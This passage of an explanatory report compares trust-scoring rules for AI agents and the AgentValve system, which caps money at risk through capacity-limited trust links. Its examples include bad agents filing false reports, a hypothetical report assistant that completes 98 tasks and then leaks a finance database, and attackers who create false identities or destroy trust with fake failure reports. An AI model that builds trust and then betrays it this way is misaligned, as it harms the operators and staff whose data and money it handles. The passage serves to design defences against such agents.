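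Ye and Steinhardt tested the symmetric and escalating penalties in 12 settings, each pairing a simulation with a type of bad agent. Escalating penalties were better than symmetric ones at removing bad agents while keeping good ones in 10 settings, and ranked first or second among five methods in 11. A harsher method, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, did best in five settings where the bad agents' instructions encouraged false reports. In another setting, it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports.

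These simulations lasted only 15 rounds and included no attacks on the model that checks reports. For access decisions, the checker would have to recognise when an agent misuses a tool or data. If nobody notices that the assistant has disclosed staff comments, the task counts as a good outcome under all three penalties.

### One betrayal after 98 good tasks

Suppose the report assistant completes 98 small tasks without a problem. Its beta score is (98 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.99. It then leaks the whole finance database, and its score falls to 99/101 = 0.98. This is still well above the 0.9 required for the highest access tier, because the formula gives the leak the same weight as one badly prepared table.

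Other rules react more strongly. In this comparison, each small task is worth $1 and the betrayal costs $1,000.

| Rule | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalty | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Beta formula, with earlier outcomes multiplied by 0.9 each time | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Beta formula, with each outcome weighted by its value in dollars | 0.99 | 0.09 |

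The escalating penalty does little here because it depends on the number of offences, not their size. Weighting by value, which Jøsang and Ismail suggested, makes a second large betrayal much harder. But none of the rules prevents the first one, since the score falls only after the loss. To limit that loss, the system has to restrict how much an agent can put at risk, however good its score.

### How AgentValve caps the value at risk

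Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply the idea of maximum flow to payments between agents. Their system, AgentValve, keeps a network of trust links on a blockchain, each with a capacity in money. A payment can go through only if links from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity to cover it:

1. The buyer's software looks for a route, which may combine several paths.
2. A smart contract checks the capacity of every link on the route. If it is sufficient, the contract transfers the money and reserves the same amount of capacity in one indivisible step.
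3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds the value of the payment to a direct link from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer reports a failure, the contract permanently removes the reserved capacity.
5. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or misses the deadline, the contract releases the capacity but adds no trust.

The reservation prevents an attacker from using the same trust for many identities at once. At any moment,

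money at risk ≤ total capacity of links from honest agents to the attacker's identities.

Suppose honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10. The group can then put at most $20 of the honest agents' money at risk, even if it creates more identities or gives its internal links a capacity of $1,000.

AgentValve also limits how much a seller can cheat buyers after building a reputation on small tasks. The seller's capacity grows with the value of its successful work rather than the number of good ratings. For example, a seller that starts with $10 of capacity and completes 98 tasks worth $1 each can gain another $98. It could then cheat buyers out of up to $108.

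Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 false identities, using artificial networks and one derived from real payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum. The total at risk stayed at the original limit under AgentValve, but grew to 10,000 times that limit under two simpler policies, based on the number of positive ratings and on the reported value of past transactions. The researchers set up the simpler policies so that every identity added the same amount of risk, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software follows the mathematical rule.

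A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by reporting failures. It first has to gain capacity by paying honest sellers, and the maximum route length limits the damage. If a route can have at most H links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. A 10-link maximum still allows up to $9 of lost capacity for every dollar paid.

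The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, but not total losses over time. Satisfied buyers keep adding capacity, and a buyer who notices a fraud after the deadline cannot remove the capacity that the seller used, so the seller could use it to cheat again. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice fraud, but it also keeps capacity reserved for longer, which a malicious buyer could exploit to block other payments.

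### The cost to honest newcomers

A new seller has no incoming trust, so AgentValve lets it buy some by paying a non-refundable fee for a link of equal capacity from a "TrustRoot", one of a few accounts that the system treats as honest. To accept a first order of $50, a seller may have to pay $50 before it earns anything. The fee is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. A cheat who buys $50 of capacity can use it to put no more than $50 at risk at any one time. An honest seller pays the same fee and recovers it only if it wins enough business.

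New buyers can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without paying this fee, but only if the seller has enough capacity from the same TrustRoot. The system therefore remains open to everyone but depends on a small group of trusted accounts.

Honest participants also lose transactions when the network has too few links. The network derived from Ethereum payments contained 1,055 owners and only 1,628 links, even though the researchers assumed that every past payment had satisfied the buyer. Only 1.8 per cent of possible buyer-seller pairs had any route between them. The researchers sampled 100 payments between connected pairs, each worth no more than about $12. For 44 of these payments, no combination of routes had enough capacity. AgentValve approved 50 of the 100 when it could use up to eight routes of at most ten links each.

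Under the same limits, it approved every sampled payment in a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents. The low approval rate may therefore improve as a market grows, although a real market might never develop the artificial network's evenly distributed links.

AgentValve's limit works best for purchases, because a failed purchase uses up a known amount of money. Access to data is harder to cap this way. Finance could limit the number of refund records that all new assistants together may read in a day. That would prevent an operator from multiplying its access through false identities, but it would not reliably limit the harm, because a single record may contain the most sensitive staff comment.
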